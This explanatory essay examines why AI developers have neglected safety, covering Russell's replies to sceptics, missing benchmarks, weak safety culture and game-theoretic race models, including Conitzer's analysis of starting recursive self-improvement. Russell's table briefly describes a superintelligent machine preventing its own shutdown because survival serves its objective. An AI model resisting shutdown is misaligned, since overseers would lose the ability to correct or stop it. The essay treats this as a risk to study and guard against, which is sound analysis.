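For most of the past two decades, dangerous AI looked remote, and nobody knew what form it would take. Andrew Ng, a member of the 2009 panel, compared worrying about it to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Early safety researchers might also have studied the wrong systems. Deep learning replaced most earlier methods for vision and language in the 2010s, and safety techniques designed for those methods would have become obsolete.

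Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, replies that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as when the danger arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He also thinks Ng's comparison is misleading, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas researchers are spending huge sums to make AI more capable. A closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

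Suppose preparation takes 15 years, and there is a 10 per cent chance that dangerous AI arrives within 15 years. Even someone who starts today has a 10 per cent chance of being too late, and that chance rises with each year of delay. This reasoning holds even if dangerous AI probably won't arrive soon. Russell wrote in Scientific American that there were probably decades in which to plan. He also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, one day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This single case shows how little warning experts may get, though not how often they are wrong in this way.

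The asteroid comparison is also imperfect, because engineers would know what they had to deflect, whereas AI researchers in 2009 did not know what kind of machine they had to make safe. But some preparation was possible without knowing that. Trained people, test data and careful habits would have remained useful after methods changed, and a few more safety researchers in 2009 could have trained many more by the time deep learning became dominant.

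### Professional identity and denial

Russell doubts that most sceptics had considered the question at all. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) collects the reasons that researchers and commentators give for not engaging with it. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), he puts the worst under the heading "Instantly Regrettable Remarks" and attributes them all to well-known AI researchers. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. The table lists some of the more serious reasons.

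| Reason for not worrying | Russell's reply |
|---|---|
| People can always switch the machine off | A superintelligent machine would expect this and prevent it, because it can't achieve its objective when it is off |
| Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing | By that logic, humans are not smarter than chimpanzees |
| Superhuman AI is impossible | Nobody has evidence that no arrangement of atoms can outperform the brain |
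| Machines won't want to survive unless people build that in | Survival helps a machine achieve almost any objective |
| Nobody can control research | Scientists already have ethical agreements on gene editing |
| The warnings are Luddism | Nuclear engineers who want to control fission are not Luddites |
| Critics forget the benefits of AI | There will be no benefits if the risks are not dealt with |

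Russell suspects the main cause is tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against what feels like an attack. His best example comes from the hundred-year Stanford programme that Horvitz proposed after the 2009 panel. One of its reports stated that there was "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". The report gave no argument for this, and Russell finds it odd to defend AI research by claiming it will never succeed. He compares it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

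The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, gives a more sympathetic account. After the "AI winters", when the field had a bad reputation for overpromising, academics learned to prefer rigorous results to predictions. He recalls being taken aback at an event at Asilomar in 2017, when a stranger's first words to him were a question about when the intelligence explosion would happen. Such caution about predictions is usually a professional virtue, but it also makes an unusual danger embarrassing to discuss, as the doctoral student who feared ridicule in 2025 found.

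Explaining disagreement by motive doesn't show who is right. Russell objects when Oren Etzioni accuses worried people of Luddism, and sceptics could object to the charge of "tribalism" for the same reason. Russell also chose which remarks to include, so his collection can't show how a typical sceptic reasoned. Dietterich and Horvitz's 2015 argument from computational complexity, for example, is much harder to dismiss than the remark about calculators.

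Russell's claim was also fairly modest. As Slate Star Codex points out, he assumed only that machines would eventually become smarter than people and that this might be worth worrying about, not that takeoff would be fast. A researcher could accept every reply in the table and still think a hard takeoff very unlikely. Russell ends the chapter with Scott Alexander's observation that sceptics and believers both wanted a few bright people to start working on the problem. If that is true, denial can't explain why so few people did.

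### Missing methods

Researchers who took the danger seriously may still have had no good way to work on it. Machine learning advances largely through benchmarks, shared tests that give every method a score. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, let a doctoral student compare a new idea with everyone else's and find out quickly whether it worked. No such test existed for whether a superintelligent machine would stay under control, so a student who chose that problem would have struggled to show reviewers any progress.

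It was also unclear what counted as a safe AI system. *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, a report from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, covers a January 2023 workshop for AI researchers, lawyers and safety engineers from other fields. It identifies defining a "safe" AI system as the first challenge in establishing AI safety as a field, mainly because malfunctions are so hard to predict. AI researchers can't measure the risk of people permanently losing control of AI by counting cases, as aviation engineers count accidents per million flights, because that would mean waiting for it to happen.

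This explanation fits the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which many researchers called alignment important but thought other work was more valuable. It fits security less well. Researchers have long been able to measure how often altered images fool a model, and they have published many papers on the problem, yet most practitioners left their systems undefended. A benchmark can therefore lead to more research without leading practitioners to use the results. Other precautions, such as keeping model weights off laptops, did not require a benchmark.

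The lack of safety benchmarks may also be a result of neglect. Researchers spent years building ImageNet because they cared about recognising images. If they had cared as much about safety, they might have built more tests for it sooner, though nobody could have tested a superintelligent machine in 2009.

### Weak safety culture

In aviation and nuclear power, people take many precautions out of habit, without consulting a forecast. David Manheim, who studies AI risk and policy, argues that AI needs a similar safety culture but will have trouble building one. Where people don't care about safety, he expects audits and standards to turn into box-ticking, as when carmakers cheated on emissions tests. He gives several reasons why habits from other industries transfer poorly:

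- A safety culture usually requires agreement about the risks, which AI researchers don't have.
- People pay more attention to dangers that they meet regularly or that could hurt them personally. Most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on somebody else.
- Other industries reinforce their habits with checklists and drills for known failures. Most AI risks don't lend themselves to such routines.
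- AI took its norms from universities, where few people consider the risks of their work, and from start-ups that want to move fast.

In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group, at an event run by the non-profit FAR.AI, that tried to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer security to ensuring that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He concluded that the members had very different outcomes in mind, although all of them were sceptical about going ahead. A company whose staff also disagree about whether there is any danger would find it even harder to agree on a checklist.

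But AI developers may still have a lot to learn from other industries. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds* looks for common features of risk management in nuclear energy, aviation, food and pharmaceuticals, and argues that AI developers needn't start from scratch. Manheim also has some hope for audits, for methods of anticipating future failures, and for red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail.

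A more awkward objection is that the explanation is nearly circular. If people skip precautions because they lack the habit of taking them, it remains to be explained why they lack the habit. The habit may be weak partly because AI has not yet had a disaster comparable to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, after which the nuclear industry reformed its safety culture.

According to Russell, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected to warnings about AI because he expected the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to deal with any serious danger. Russell replied that a working safety culture consists of people pointing out what could go wrong. He added that accidents had prevented much of the nuclear industry's growth. From 1991 to 2010, the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl.

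### Competition

A developer can believe in the danger, know what to do about it and still skip precautions because a rival might win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams and an *e* of 1 makes a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

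Suppose that both teams know the leader is ahead by *D* (Δ in the paper), and that the leader chooses safety *s*. The rival can accept defeat, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. Or it can cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D* and win, which is worth almost *s* − *D*. Accepting defeat is at least as good as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *D*, or equivalently *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader can therefore afford a safety level of *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. Any more would tempt the rival to overtake.

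With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, a leader that chose a safety level of 0.6 would be overtaken, because the rival would get 0.3 by accepting defeat and almost 0.4 by overtaking. At 0.4 both choices are worth 0.2, so the rival gains nothing by overtaking. The leader therefore settles on 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.2, the leader could take every precaution. If the two teams were exactly level, any enmity would reduce safety to zero.

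The result depends on the strong assumptions that teams choose their level of safety only once, that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and that every precaution slows down the team that takes it. The model therefore fits lengthy testing better than the protection of an AI's weights, which can help a company keep its lead.

### Why information about rivals can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues found that the teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. The table applies their formulas to three cases. Each team's capability is random, between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as 1 extra unit of capability. A high *µ* therefore means that capability matters more than risk-taking.

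| What each team knows | Disaster: 2 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | Disaster: 5 teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | Disaster: 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

With two teams and a high *µ*, teams that know nothing take full precautions, because a small cut in safety is unlikely to decide the race and adds risk if they were going to win anyway. Once they can see each other's capabilities, a leader with a close rival has to cut its safety. A leader that is far ahead can take full precautions, but that is no safer than what teams that know nothing already do, so it doesn't offset the added risk in close races. The last column shows an exception, where enmity and *µ* are both low and it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

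Later models give less pessimistic results about the effects of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, capability is fixed and teams choose once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a constant rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when this risk is low and slow to the pace of safety research when it is high, even without government intervention. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last.

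For example, suppose that racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20 per cent a year and that safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm. If the risk is constant once they pass the safety limit, both firms do better by slowing down when that risk exceeds (1 − 0.5) × 20, or about 10 per cent a year. Self-interest alone therefore favours restraint only when the danger is alarmingly high. Firms that also cared about harm to everyone else would slow down sooner.

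Hidden progress makes restraint harder in this model, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Transparency therefore helps when rivals can react to what they learn. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each firm would stop if and only if the other did when the risk is high, but they end up in a war of attrition if they can't observe each other well.

What a company reveals can also affect how hard its rivals compete. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that news about a rival's capabilities can increase or reduce competition between states, which compete less when they discover they are far apart. In the model in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a laboratory decides whether to publish evidence of a hazard. The hazard gives a competitor a reason not to rush, but if the warning suggests that the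 laboratory has made progress, the competitor may also have more to gain from investing early. Such a laboratory might stay silent for the sake of safety, and outsiders would struggle to tell its silence from ordinary commercial secrecy.

### An experiment with a race

People don't always behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants for a game of at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

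Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that players' general attitudes to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, with nearly double the odds in the fullest analyses.

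The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind tended to take more risks, but the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and barely so. The researchers found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested again. The risk in the game also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

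### Whether to start recursive self-improvement

Conitzer applied game theory to a decision that frontier companies may soon face. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains 1, and the process does expected damage *r* to both players. If both start, each suffers 2*r* if the risks add together, but only *r* if they don't because such a process either always ends in disaster or never does. The table shows one player's payoffs.

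| Damage *r* | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, risks add up | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | Both start and are better off |
| 0.75, risks add up | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | Both start and are worse off |
| 1.5, risks add up | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | Neither starts |
| 1.5, risks don't add up | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 | Both start, or neither does |

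The case with damage of 0.75 is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by starting, whether or not the other does, although both would prefer that neither started. The AI race, which people often describe this way, is a Prisoner's Dilemma only if the danger is neither too small nor too large. If the risks don't add together, it isn't one at any level of danger.

Conitzer thinks the last case is closest to the argument that a rival will start anyway, so a company might as well get the benefits too. He compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but if each expects the other to light one, going without won't save the house. Conitzer thinks people could end up in this situation if they had always lit tiny candles and only large ones were now on sale. AI companies may likewise have got used to pushing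 ahead when the systems were weaker. He believes they should be able to coordinate so that none of them starts.

The analysis treats starting recursive self-improvement as a single choice by equal players who know the size of the risk. Conitzer warns that in reality nobody understands the risks, and that there may be no sharp moment of decision unless people create one by agreeing on a clear limit.

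### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics think describing AI development as a race makes the danger worse. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) warned that both talk of a race and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies strategically invoke national security to resist regulation. For instance, Senator Ted Cruz said when announcing a hearing in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules.

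Others doubt that racing would benefit even the winner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe, that the winner might not be able to dominate the losers, and that cooperation could deliver most of the benefits more safely. Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) likewise argues that going fast isn't clearly good even from a selfish point of view. If they are right, companies and governments that race are mistaken about their own interests, and better arguments might persuade them to stop.

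The models suggest that talk could matter when each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In Conitzer's house, for example, a widespread belief that everyone will light candles can lead the neighbours to light them. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, however, both players would start, whatever they believed about each other. Hostile talk could also raise enmity, and in the earlier example with a lead of 0.2, raising enmity from 0.2 to 0.5 increases the chance of disaster from zero to 60 per cent. But talk alone doesn't create the rivalry, because companies do compete for customers, investors and a limited number of researchers.

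### How evidence could tell the explanations apart

Several of these explanations may be true at once, perhaps for different people. They still lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable doubt | People take more precautions as they come to expect dangerous AI sooner | People who expect it within a few years still take few |
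| Denial | Researchers admit more concern anonymously than in public, and find new objections when old ones fail | Sceptics change their minds when the evidence changes |
| Missing methods | Work on a problem grows after someone finds a good way to measure it | People also neglect precautions that are easy to measure or need no measurement |
| Weak safety culture | Companies overlook cheap precautions that nobody opposes | Companies take the cheap precautions reliably and resist only the expensive ones |
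| Competition | Precautions weaken when a rival gets close, and recover when rivals verifiably hold back | Developers without close rivals are just as careless |

Failures to take easy precautions help distinguish the effects of competition from those of a weak safety culture. A company may refuse to delay a model for six months because it fears its rivals, but it gains almost no advantage over them by not checking whether its safety filters work.

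Distinguishing doubt from denial is harder, because a thoughtful sceptic and a defensive one may say the same things. Researchers could ask sceptics in advance what evidence would change their minds, then check whether it does when it appears. They could also compare people's anonymous survey answers with what the same people say under their own names.

Similarly, if safety work grew after someone published a new benchmark, the benchmark might have caused the growth, or people might have built it because they were already becoming interested in the problem. It would be better to compare problems that researchers considered equally important beforehand, only some of which later got a good benchmark.

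Accidents are of limited use in telling whether scepticism or a poor safety culture slowed the adoption of precautions. A sceptic who learns from a serious accident would take more precautions, and so would a company whose safety culture improves because of it. The changes would differ in how long they last, since habits should survive after the memory of the accident fades, whereas precautions that depend on fear may not.
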